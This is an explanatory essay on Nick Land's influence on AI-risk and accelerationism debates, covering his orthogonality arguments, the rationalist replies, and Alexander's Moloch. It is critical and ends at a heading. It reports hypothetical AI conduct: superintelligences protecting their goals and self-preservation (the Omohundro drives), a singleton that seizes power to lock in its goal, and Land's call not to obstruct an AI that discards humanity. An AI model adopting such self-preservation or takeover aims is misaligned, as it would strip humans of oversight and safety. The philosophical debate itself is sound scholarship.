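# Nick Land's influence on debates about AI risk and accelerationism since 2013

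## Who Nick Land is and how his blog reached people who think about AI

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher who holds that capitalism and artificial intelligence are a single process, that this process will eventually have no use for human beings, and that people should not obstruct it. He taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, moved to Shanghai, and returned to public notice in the 2010s as a far-right blogger. From 2013 he used his blog to argue with the online community that developed much of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from harming people. Some of his terms have since appeared in investors' manifestos and AI laboratories, often with different meanings. According to a New Yorker profile, which Kritik Bakis reposted as *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called Land his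 "favorite philosopher".

### Warwick and "Meltdown"

Land took his doctorate at Essex in 1987 with a thesis on Heidegger and began teaching at Warwick the same year. He objected to the assumption, which he traced to Kant, that philosophy has to start from the human mind. In Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), one of his doctoral students recalls a staff talk in which Land proposed looking at death from the standpoint of the rats that carried the Black Death into Europe. When an older professor asked where this fitted into human experience, Land answered that human experience deserved study about as much as the experience of sea slugs did.

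Land drew much of his positive doctrine from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They described capitalism as a force of "deterritorialization", meaning that it dissolves the customs and taboos that held earlier societies in place, and they wondered whether the revolutionary course might be to push this process further instead of resisting it. In *Escape Velocities*, the left-wing theorist Alex Williams (2013) points out that Deleuze and Guattari ended by advising caution, which Land abandoned. Land made capital itself the agent of history, treated politics and morality as obstacles, and expected an emerging planetary intelligence to discard humanity as a hindrance.

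The best-known statement of this is "Meltdown", the talk with which Land closed a Warwick conference called Virtual Futures on 8 May 1994. (The New Yorker profile says he spoke at ten in the morning, but the programme in Stivale (1994), *Charles J. Stivale's Synopsis of VF 1994*, written up three weeks after the conference, says five in the afternoon.) The talk begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity". Technocapital is Land's word for markets and technology as a single process with its own direction, in which commerce pays for better machines and better machines speed up commerce. Futurists use "singularity" to mean the point at which machine intelligence takes over its own improvement. In Land's story, markets learn to "manufacture intelligence" while governments panic. The talk's most famous line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". D'Ancona's article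 *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* opened with it three decades later.

The abstract that Land gave the audience, which Stivale copied into his report, contains a countdown of turning points in modernity, including 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008 and 2010. Each gap is half the one before (64 years, then 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2), so the dates converge on 2012. No meltdown happened that year, and the abstract mentions no data behind the halving. The abstract also describes "feral connectionist-AI" escaping from "Asimov-ROM". Connectionism is an older name for work on neural networks, systems that learn from examples, and Isaac Asimov wrote stories about robots with built-in laws of conduct. So Land was already imagining, in 1994, an AI that learns its behaviour and does not stay within the rules its makers install, but he gave no reason why the rules would fail.

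People in the room challenged Land on claims like these. David Porush, visiting from the Technion in Israel, thought it irresponsible to unleash an apocalypse as a form of pleasure, and Land replied that he had little sympathy with the concept of responsibility. The philosopher Manuel De Landa warned that anyone who tears down social structures too fast may find them coming back harder than before. Stivale writes that Land fell dramatically silent when another participant asked him for one example of the tools he believed were already at hand.

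In late 1995 Land and the cyberfeminist writer Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at Warwick. Its students, artists and philosophers mixed cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, with science fiction, dance music and the occult. Mark Fisher, later an influential critic of neoliberalism, was a member. According to the art magazine Spike (2025), the university's official records contain no acknowledgement that the unit existed.

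Land left Warwick in 1998. He resigned according to most accounts, but lost his job according to the New Yorker profile. The *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena*, the 2011 collection of his writings, puts the word "retired" in inverted commas. He had a breakdown after a period of heavy amphetamine use, and in the early 2000s he reappeared in Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist and travel-guide editor. According to the same introduction, philosophers had more or less forgotten him by then, but artists and writers had not.

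Land's position, accelerationism, got its name from an opponent, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys. In a blog post on 20 October 2008, *Accelerationism*, Noys said he had coined the word, unless someone had used it earlier. The novelist Roger Zelazny had used it in 1967, but in a different sense. Noys meant the idea, which he found in French theory of the early 1970s, that the way to beat capitalism is to radicalise it until it dissolves itself ("the worse the better"). The idea made him nervous, and he preferred Walter Benjamin's suggestion that revolution might be humanity reaching for the emergency brake. He included the definition in a book in 2010, and *Accelerated Times*, an official University of Chichester account of his research, dates the coinage to that year.

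Noys's 2008 post on accelerationism moves from Marx through Brecht to Jean-François Lyotard and does not mention Land, so the New Yorker profile is not quite right to say that Noys invented the word to describe him. By 2013, Williams was calling Land the key figure in the discussion, and Land adopted the label in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, while acknowledging that Noys had applied it "critically". Leftists, far-right militants and technology investors have all since used it for their own purposes.

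### Neoreaction and "The Dark Enlightenment"

Land's politics had meanwhile reversed. Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, describes early essays in which he attacked capitalism for maintaining a kind of global apartheid and looked to women's revolt to help bring it down. Wark chooses not to interpret these essays through Land's later views, and the essays themselves give some support for that choice.

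Land's later views owe a good deal to Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Yarvin argued that democracy had failed and that states should operate as companies under a chief executive. He called the universities and the press "the Cathedral" and regarded them as the real governing power in liberal societies. The blogs that formed around these ideas became known as neoreaction, or NRx. In *The Darkness Before the Right*, MacDougald sorts them into religious traditionalists, white nationalists and "techno-commercialists", who do not always get along. Land is the leading figure among the techno-commercialists.

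In 2012 Land published "The Dark Enlightenment", an essay of more than 27,000 words that gave the neoreactionary movement its other name. In MacDougald's summary, the essay argues that democracy creates bad incentives. Politicians who face an election cannot plan past it, and parties compete by offering voters benefits, so the state's role in the economy keeps growing, with only brief reversals. Land's remedy is to abolish elections and appoint a national chief executive. Citizens would lose "voice", their say in collective decisions, but keep "exit", the freedom to leave. For hardcore neoreactionaries, he wrote, democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself". MacDougald doubts the facts behind this argument, because authoritarian governments do not seem any more stable than democratic ones, and American trends in top tax rates, executive pay and union membership are hard to reconcile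 with a steady move to the left.

The essay is also about race. Neoreactionaries commonly believe that heredity makes races differ in ability and conduct, a belief they call "race realism". Land discusses the movement's racism at length, and MacDougald describes him as tiptoeing around the movement's uglier aspects. Land went further on his blog, where he used the term "hyper-racism" for a future in which elites, by pairing off with one another, diverge genetically from everyone else. The writer in Spike accuses him of "rampant antisemitism". In March 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, where he had been teaching, ended its relationship with him over tweets about Muslims and immigrants. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, describes right accelerationism, which he sees embodied in Land, as a politics of "caste, selection, and annihilation". For these reasons, many people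 refuse to read Land, even on machines.

Land's politics are connected to his views on machines. Other neoreactionaries wanted social order or a white homeland. As MacDougald reads him, Land objects to the Cathedral because it is the sum of all political efforts to hold capitalism back from its technological singularity. A reader can accept Land's account of capitalism and reject everything he believes about race, but it is harder to separate that account from his hostility to democracy, because he thinks democracy is the main thing slowing capitalism down.

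### The AI-risk ideas he argued with

While Land was in Shanghai, a different group of bloggers was working out why advanced AI might be dangerous. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky was at first "on the side of the machines", in the magazine Arc's words, and wanted to hurry superintelligence along. He later concluded that a superintelligence would probably be lethal unless somebody first learned how to give it the right goals. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a scenario they nicknamed "foom", and they later had the exchange collected as a book. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and AI, and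 its regulars became known as rationalists.

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any terminal goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, as if intelligence and goals were the axes of a graph and an agent could be at almost any point on it.) Bostrom's example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine whose one terminal goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence would help it get more paperclips but would not lead it to notice that they are a silly thing to want. Protecting itself and its goal would be instrumental goals, because there would be fewer paperclips if someone switched it off or changed what it wanted.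 Getting more metal and energy would be another, since it could use them whatever its plan, and it would have no reason to leave people the supplies they live on.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal calls for instrumental goals such as self-preservation, efficiency and gaining resources. These are now known as the Omohundro drives. Together, the drives and the orthogonality thesis imply that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without hating anyone or malfunctioning, which is what worried Yudkowsky. He used "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence that acts on human values and "unfriendly" for one that does not. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which goals are possible, so some may still be far more likely than others in the machines people build. But if it is true, nobody can rely on a machine to have good values just because it is intelligent.

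### Xenosystems

Land launched his blog Xenosystems, also titled Outside in, in 2013. Most of it was neoreactionary commentary in short posts, but he often returned to LessWrong's ideas, especially the orthogonality thesis. He and the site's rationalists both took superintelligence seriously at a time when few academics did. Neither expected it to serve human purposes by default, but they disagreed about whether that was a disaster to prevent.

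Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was among the most widely read in the rationalist community, wrote long replies to neoreaction and to Land. A few people were active in both circles. The documented case is Michael Anissimov, a former media director of MIRI, who in 2013 helped start a neoreactionary blog called More Right, a play on LessWrong's name. Yudkowsky publicly disowned the connection. The circles also shared a patron, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who gave money to MIRI and backed Yarvin's software company.

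On the available record, Land was reading the rationalists closely from 2013, and some of them were reading him, mostly in order to disagree. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, an excerpt from a book of that title, introduces Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land as its three main characters. Readers who meet the three names together may suppose that they formed one school, but one former employee and one rich donor are too little evidence for that.

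Xenosystems went offline in 2022, and for a while readers could find its posts only in web archives. In 2024 Passage Publishing published a selection as a book, *Xenosystems*, arranged by theme rather than date. That September Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher writing as jessicata (2024), discussed it at length on LessWrong in *Book review*. She wrote that she had met a few "Landians" over the previous couple of years, and that they generally told newcomers to start with the blog rather than Land's academic work.

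By early 2026 Land had an audience inside the AI industry. In February he flew to San Francisco for a party in his honour at the home of David Holz, who founded the image-generation company Midjourney. He met Yarvin there for the first time, and The New Yorker's reporter found that the two had little to say to each other. Later a crowd of mostly young people followed Land out to a fire pit, and many of them mentioned working for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. They asked very vague questions about human destiny, which did not suggest right-wing sympathies. It is unclear from the profile how many of them had read the blog or did anything differently at work because of it.

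## Land's argument that a superintelligence would pursue intelligence itself, and the replies

Land disagreed with the rationalists mainly over Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. He holds that a mind that keeps growing more intelligent will come to pursue intelligence itself, whatever its makers intended. He argued for this on Xenosystems in "Against Orthogonality" (2013), "Will-to-Think" and a few shorter posts, making separate arguments about where purposes come from, what a thinking being can consistently want, and which minds would survive competition.

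Land did not mean his argument to be reassuring. Some readers objected that a superintelligence with no purpose except its own growth would be the end of humanity. He replied that this is no reason to think the view false, and he is right on that narrow point.

### Where purposes come from

"Against Orthogonality" starts from the Omohundro drives, which both sides accept. Land goes much further, arguing that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He bases this on a claim about natural history: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."

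In this argument, hypertrophy is the overgrowth of a means into something valued for its own sake. For instance, a taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find energy and so have children, and their descendants now enjoy sweets for their own sake. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the blogger Pollack extends the idea to altruism, justice, loyalty and love, which a strict naturalist would explain as adaptations that helped social mammals pass on their genes. Land also thinks it unscientific to look for purposes outside nature. He concludes that if every value inside nature is an overgrown means and there are no values outside it, then only means exist.

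Pollack grants that the claim about nature may be true, but calls the refusal to look outside nature a statement of faith. His more damaging objection is that if the world contains no higher purpose, nobody is obliged to serve intelligence either, and he may as well choose to love his neighbour.

More seriously, the argument does not refute the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has all the drives because it wants paperclips, so finding the same drives in every advanced mind doesn't show what those minds ultimately want. The natural history, if anything, supports Bostrom, because means have turned into a great variety of ends. The taste for sweets, however it began, is now a terminal value, and so are many people's attachments to music or to dead relatives. Even a drive for self-preservation doesn't determine what is worth preserving. One LessWrong commenter observed that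 an agent whose sense of itself includes making sure that some particular thing happens will behave just as if that thing were its terminal goal.

In "Stupid Monsters" Land tries to close this gap. He argues that an advanced intelligence must be able to work on itself, so it would examine its values as well as its methods and give up a fixation on paperclips. He points out that evolution failed to make human beings care about maximizing their genes, and that Moses had no lasting success with his laws either. Yudkowsky cites the same evolutionary failure as a reason to expect trouble in giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The failure does suggest that minds drift away from whatever shaped them, but not that they drift towards intelligence. People who use contraception, for example, mostly haven't made self-improvement their goal instead.

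### Gandhi and the two pills

Yudkowsky used Gandhi to explain why an AI would protect its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed and can see that taking it would lead him to kill. A paperclip maximizer would protect its goal for the same reason.

Land thought this example too easy, because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do to him. In "Will-to-Think" he replaces it with a pill that will greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence and may also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot work out the changes beforehand, because only the more intelligent Gandhi could follow the reasoning that leads to them. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. Refusing it means ranking one's present values above intelligence. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to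 doing the right thing, and he regards any answer but no as "self-destructively contradictory".

Land argues that Gandhi's refusal involves a contradiction. If Gandhi has a reason for refusing, he reached it by thinking, so he has already accepted that thought may judge his values. If he has no reason, there is nothing to discuss and the only question left is which side will win, where Land believes the side willing to think has the advantage too.

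But Gandhi can use the mind he has to conclude that the pill is a bad gamble, much as a person can decide, after some thought, to stop thinking about a problem and go to bed. Relying on thought to settle one question does not commit him to wanting more of it whatever the consequences.

Gandhi also has more than two options. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's LessWrong review of Land's book suggested that he could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to change his values, or first work out what it means to preserve a value at all. Taylor replied that this preparation is itself thinking, and will change his values anyway. The commenter was not persuaded, since some people study the foundations of ethics, decide that there are no moral facts to discover, and keep the values they had.

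Taylor would take the second pill, and her defence of doing so is still the most useful discussion of it. She argues that most human values are too vague to apply to the situations a superintelligence would face. A rabbit, for example, has no preference about how stars should be arranged into computing matter, and it would have to become able to think about stars before it could have one. People who want a say in the far future are in a similar position, so they cannot simply keep their current values fixed. This is a good argument for reflecting on one's values, but it does not show that reflection always ends in a desire for more intelligence.

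Land calls a superintelligence devoted to thought Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. He concludes, "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus ..." He means that anyone with a problem would do best to create a superior mind to solve it.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks this step in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025). He says he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is what he really wants. Land had appealed to the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who held that longer, more roundabout methods of production can yield more. Negarestani answers that such a detour is still a means, however long it gets. If everything people want did have to pass through a single machine, he thinks the sane response would be to demand the right to contest or bypass it. His distinction between means and ends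 seems right, and it defeats the Pythia argument as Land states it.

### Selection, with numbers

Land's remaining argument is a prediction and does not depend on what anyone ought to want. He argues that an intelligence that uses its abilities to improve itself will out-compete one that uses them to pursue any other goal.

An example of compound growth shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One puts everything into improving itself and grows by 10% a period. The other puts a little into making paperclips and grows by 9%. After *n* periods, the first has (1.10/1.09)ⁿ times the resources of the second, which is about 2.5 times after 100 periods and about 96 times after 500. If both need the same materials, the paperclip-maker will eventually lose them.

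But the paperclip-maker wants the largest possible total and need not hurry, so its best plan is to make no paperclips for now, grow at 10% like its rival, and turn everything into paperclips at the end. The factor is then (1.10/1.10)ⁿ, which is 1 however long the race lasts. Readers on LessWrong made the same point in 2019. One said that a competent paperclip maximizer would not start by turning the Earth into paperclips, because the planet would be more useful to it as a base for colonising the galaxy.

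So Land must also assume that merely having a fixed goal slows a mind down, even while the mind isn't acting on it. This slowdown must also persist. In the earlier example, a machine that always grew one percentage point more slowly fell behind by a factor of 96. But if the handicap starts at one point and halves every period, because the machine learns to keep its goal with less slowdown, it never falls even 2% behind.

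The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), tries to supply the missing premise. The essay is the most careful defence of Land's position so far, partly because it concedes so much. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible in principle, and that a stupid but powerful system could do enormous harm before it reflected on anything. The remaining claim is about likelihood, that among minds that arise, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals directly involve intelligence should have an advantage.

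Lumpenspace argues that a paperclip maximizer would tend to lose to rivals that had no such goal to preserve, though it might sometimes manage to compete. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, tied to bent wire and sheets of paper, so a machine that kept revising its physics would have to keep working out what counted as one. It would also have to keep treating paperclips as its final purpose after discovering that it acquired this purpose by an accident of training, and reject changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable.

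That is a real consideration, but nobody has measured how much effort this takes. Keeping a definition of paperclips up to date might take a steady share of a machine's effort, or a trivial amount for something that can run a solar system. In the growth example, the machine falls 96 times behind in the first case and less than 2% behind in the second. Lumpenspace lists findings that would count against the essay, which Land rarely did for his own work. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. Another would be that minds built to pursue intelligence routinely lose to rivals with rigid, narrow aims.

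As evidence, lumpenspace cites human history. People descended from animals that competed for food and mates have built the Large Hadron Collider, and some have ruined their lives over chess. lumpenspace infers that crude drives broaden into richer ones as intelligence grows. This may be true, but people also remain very interested in food and mates, as lumpenspace admits, and their richer interests go in many directions.

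Selection may not favour intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so a mind that thinks more than its situation requires wastes it. One critic on LessWrong imagined swarms of space probes just clever enough to copy themselves and consume whatever energy they reached. Another pointed to ants, which have thrived without much thought. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with us for the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Taylor expected successful groups to combine many kinds of mind, including very intelligent ones. Both replies support the view that intelligence is important for winning, but not that the winners would pursue it for its own sake.

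Negarestani describes this mistake as confusing a trait that was "selected", meaning that the survivors happen to have it, with one that was "selected for", meaning that they survived because of it. If every surviving superintelligence turned out to be good at improving itself, that would show that self-improvement helps, but not that wanting it for its own sake helps any more than wanting it as a means of making paperclips.

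Negarestani also objects that Land treats whatever prevails as if it deserved to. This matters if Land is telling people what to welcome, as he often is. The objection does not count against Land's prediction itself, which could be true even if the outcome were dreadful.

### Could a winner lock its goal in?

A mind with a fixed goal does not need to keep up with its rivals for 500 periods if it can end the competition after ten. It might become a singleton, an agent powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising, and then make paperclips indefinitely. Lumpenspace calls this possibility "the real crux" and does not rule it out.

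The defence is that a singleton would always need intelligence, because it would have to repair itself, manage its territory, control its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully foresee. In the discussion below the essay, lumpenspace compared a singleton to Rome and the British Empire, which decayed even though they dominated the worlds they knew.

The comparison to those empires is weak. They always had neighbours, and their rulers died and left power to people with other ideas, whereas a machine might copy its goal exactly from one version to the next. The need for constant vigilance also gives a singleton an instrumental reason to stay intelligent, which a paperclip maximizer can have too. Lumpenspace doubts that a creature clever enough to conquer everything would never notice that its goal is a leftover from training. But it could notice and not mind, just as most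 people who learn why they enjoy sugar go on enjoying it.

The defence by lumpenspace does establish that permanently locking in a goal would be difficult. Present AI systems do not have a goal written in one place, and nobody knows how to make one keep the same goal through unlimited rebuilding. But if lock-in fails, the goal might drift anywhere. A LessWrong commenter noted that "more intelligence" is not even a single goal, since a mind could get better at endlessly many kinds of mathematics and be clever in endlessly many ways.

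### Taylor's oblique alternative

In autumn 2024 Taylor proposed a position between Bostrom's and Land's. Bostrom uses the metaphor of a right angle and Land that of a "diagonal", which Taylor takes to mean that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks both are wrong and argues instead for what she calls the obliqueness thesis, that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same ones.

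Her objection to Land comes from the standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In that theory, a perfectly rational agent has consistent preferences and acts to get the most value on average, given its beliefs. The theory does not specify what the agent should value. Two perfectly rational agents could want entirely different things, so there is no reason to expect them all to converge on the same goal.

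She objects to Bostrom that real agents have flaws, and that becoming less flawed changes what they want. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original fruit and less money. An agent clever enough to notice this has a motive to change its preferences. Agents also revise their ideas of what exists. Values defined in terms of an old theory may have no clear meaning in a new one, and researchers have found no satisfactory general method for translating them.

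Taylor adds a mathematical point about how hard it is to separate values from beliefs. An agent choosing an action *a* adds up, over every possible state of the world *w*, the probability of that state multiplied by the value of the result:

Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

The choice depends only on the products of probabilities and values. Suppose one woman thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and that staying dry is worth 10 times the nuisance of carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Her expected benefit from taking an umbrella is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and her expected nuisance is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a ratio of 2.5. Her neighbour puts the chance of rain at 50% but thinks staying dry is worth only 2.5 times the nuisance. His figures are 1.25 and 0.5, which give the same ratio. Both take umbrellas, and nobody could tell from this choice which of them thinks rain is more likely and which cares more about staying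 dry. Taylor argues that since beliefs change as an agent learns, and the line between beliefs and values is so hard to draw, it would be odd if values stayed fixed.

Taylor admits that this is one of her weaker arguments. An agent's behaviour at one moment may fit many combinations of belief and value, but its designers might still build the two as separate parts. Her arguments from inconsistency and from changing theories are better, and they count mainly against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from the basic form. The strong form adds that giving an agent a particular goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. Taylor also casts some doubt on the basic thesis, but she sees no good reason to deny that something close to a paperclip maximizer is theoretically possible.

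Taylor guessed that values lie about three degrees from the diagonal, very close to Land's position, but said she was not sure what question she was answering with that number. She also expects a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer to agree about most things for millions of years, including turning much of the Earth into computers, and to differ only over how to use the resources they gained. This assumes that an AI could do that to the Earth and still count as friendly to the people living there at the time.

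The cryptographer Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked what difference obliqueness makes in practice. If superintelligences can end up with different values, and humans could recognise only some of those values as their own, it matters as much as ever which kind people build. He thought Taylor was much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land on what to do. He seems to be right, because Land's advice to stop worrying about an AI's goals makes sense only if all superintelligences will end up with the same goals.

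### How LessWrong received the argument

For years the site's readers had little information about Land's argument. An introduction to Land posted there in 2019 covered his obscure 1990s prose, his interest in the French writer Georges Bataille and his idea of capitalism as an invasion from the future, but left out his posts on orthogonality. A commenter linked to two of those posts and asked why the introduction had omitted the material closest to the site's interests. The author explained that he had clicked on articles more or less at random.

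Taylor's review in 2024 was the first long treatment. She concluded that Land had refuted the casual version of orthogonality, in which people already know what they value and need intelligence only to get it, but she was not convinced that he had refuted Yudkowsky's. Land had mostly encountered the idea through fellow neoreactionaries such as Michael Anissimov, and Yudkowsky's fullest statement of it came later. Taylor also remarked that on LessWrong, orthogonality felt like more of a battlefield than reactionary politics.

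Lumpenspace then posted a compendium of Land's writings on the subject, reworded in plainer English. It drew downvotes and criticism. The editor's note made fun of the site's readers, and the first extract was a defence of Social Darwinism that had little to do with AI. One commenter called the compendium a "low effort propaganda pamphlet", and others could not tell which words were Land's. A few objected to the downvotes, and one of them pointed out that nobody had posted links to answers, as somebody should have if these were old and settled questions.

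The April 2026 essay led to a more substantial argument, though an unfriendly one. A critic complained that it attacked a position nobody held. He said that even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and that competition obviously makes some goals more likely than others. Lumpenspace answered that the strong thesis says goals and intelligence are unrelated, and that this was the claim in dispute. The critic's reading of the thesis is the better one. But companies train their AI systems instead of designing them from first principles, so lumpenspace's question about which goals are likely is more practical. Lumpenspace had hoped the essay might lead Yudkowsky to revise his view. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom appears to have answered Land's posts directly.

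## Capitalism as an unfriendly AI, and Scott Alexander's reply

Land regards capitalism as an artificial intelligence that has been assembling itself for centuries and has no loyalty to human beings. In Yudkowsky's terms, it would be an unfriendly AI that already exists. Scott Alexander accepted much of this description but drew the opposite conclusion. Many people in AI safety have probably met the idea through Alexander's version rather than Land's.

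### The invasion from the future

The idea goes back to Land's essay "Machinic Desire", which *Okkultes Denken*, a German selection of his writings, dates to 1993. Land wrote that what people experience as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which "must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources". The enemy is humanity, whose work and wants the AI has to use because it starts with no body or money of its own. For instance, teenagers who bought graphics cards to play games helped pay for the kind of chip that now trains AI systems.

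Part of this can be true without time travel. An investor who expects intelligent machines to be valuable will pay for their development now, so an expected future changes the present. But the cause is a forecast, and forecasts can be wrong, as Land's countdown to 2012 was. His image suggests that the destination is fixed, and investors' expectations don't support that. In *Drafting the Inhuman*, Negarestani says it is a "common romantic trope" among philosophers to picture capitalism as serving human interests while escaping human purposes.

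### Means that become ends

Land gave the idea a plainer form in "Monkey Business", a 2013 post about a dispute among neoreactionaries. Pollack explains that, on the ordinary view, an economy produces things so that people can be less hungry and freer to do what they care about. On this view, an economy that starts to pursue output for its own sake has reversed means and ends, and someone ought to correct it. Land agreed that capitalism tends towards this reversal but did not want to correct it. "Monkey business" was his name for the human priorities that would be abandoned.

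Competition provides a mechanism, because a company that pays its profits out to its owners has less to invest than a rival that reinvests them. Over time, companies that reinvest should therefore control more of the economy. This argument shows Land's debt to the Austrian school of economics, which Lê raised with him in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Böhm-Bawerk's roundabout methods of production put more and more steps between work and consumption. Land sees the added steps as growth, while others see them as a delay before consumption.

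Delayed spending still describes most companies better than a reversal does. Their owners put off spending because they expect to be richer later, and they can still spend the money then. The reversal would be complete only if nobody could ever collect the returns, or if the people who could collect them no longer had any say in what the economy made.

### In what sense is capital intelligent?

When the price of copper rises, some firms dig for more and others find ways to use less, without anyone coordinating them. Firms that guess badly lose money and shrink. If "intelligence" means solving problems by trial and feedback, capitalism is literally intelligent to some degree. So is biological evolution, though people don't generally think of it as having plans.

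An unfriendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense has a goal, predicts the results of different actions, and picks the one that serves the goal best. Nothing in a market economy compares possible futures for the economy as a whole, which is one reason crashes are unexpected. A single corporation comes closer, but its owners can change its aims and a court can dissolve it. The claim that capitalism is an unfriendly AI is therefore literal about problem-solving but only an analogy about having goals. Capitalism could still do harm without having goals, as an epidemic does.

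The Dangerous Maybe's *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* offers a more modest reading, in which capitalism is the process that brings artificial superintelligence into existence. This is easier to defend, because a process can produce an intelligence without being one, as evolution produced brains. But it drops the most striking part of Land's idea, that capitalism is itself an intelligence, and such a process might produce any number of different minds.

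An article in the art journal e-flux made a different complaint, that capitalism had failed to deliver the inhuman future Land promised and was offering "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" amid political inertia. That was a fair description of the early 2010s, but in hindsight a poor one of where capitalist investment was heading.

### Gnon

Land also used the name Gnon, a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God", for whatever it is that rewards some societies and ruins others. In "The Cult of Gnon" (2013), as quoted in niplav's *Rationalist Gods*, Gnon is "no less than reality, whatever else is believed". The "or" was useful because neoreaction included both religious traditionalists and atheists, who could agree that a society would suffer for ignoring certain rules even though they disagreed about who had made those rules. Eruditorum Press' *A Brief Magical Ritual to Neuter the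 Alt-Right* (2016) describes the name as a compromise to avoid a tedious debate about Gnon's identity.

Neoreactionaries used Gnon to present their politics as simple realism. They held that egalitarians and democrats were in revolt against nature, and that the sensible course was to find out what Gnon required and submit. But someone can accept Gnon's rules without accepting the neoreactionary remedy. They can agree, for example, that no state can keep spending money it doesn't have indefinitely, and still see no reason to abolish elections.

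Submission also needs a reason beyond Gnon's strength. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, asks whether anyone who worships strength would still do so if the strong put people in camps, or if the winner were a grey goo of self-copying machines. He adds that someone who only wants to be on the winning side should consider backing empty space, since physics seems likely to outlast capitalism.

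### Alexander's fish farms

Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" on 30 July 2014. He took Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" to stand for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value in order to keep up. Rationalists already had a habit of naming impersonal processes after gods. *Eldritch Analogies*, LessWrong's index of such names, also lists Azathoth, the "blind idiot god" that Yudkowsky used for evolution years before Land started Xenosystems. So Land was not the rationalists' source for the idea that a mindless process can be powerful and indifferent to people.

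Gasquez's *Book Notes* reproduces an example from Alexander about a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, none makes any money. A filter costs each farm $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he is $299 better off, whatever the other farmers do. His decision costs the other 999 farms $1 each. If *k* farms have switched off, each of them earns $1,000 − *k* and each farm still filtering earns $700 − *k*. The polluters always earn more than the farms still filtering, but once more than 300 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they had when everyone filtered. Farmers acting sensibly can keep switching off their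 filters until every farm earns nothing, an outcome they all hate.

Alexander saw the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races and cancer. In each, competitors trying to maximize one thing can do better by giving up something else of value. Those who do prosper, the others copy them or disappear, and everyone ends up in about the same relative position but worse off. *Moloch*, the AI Alignment Forum's reference entry by Ruby and Ravid, defines the outcome as a bad Nash equilibrium, which no one can improve by changing only their own behaviour.

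The mechanism is real, but how much of life it governs is open to question. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi summarises the sweatshop example as one of a "perfectly competitive market", and most firms do not operate in one. A firm with some profit to spare can pay better wages and survive. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that assuming 95% would give a much more hopeful picture. One speaker in the dialogue *Meditations on Mot* maintains that better technology is easier to obtain than better coordination. In the lake example, if somebody invented a filter that cost 50 cents a month, every farmer would install it without a pact, because it would save him $1.

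### A gardener for the universe

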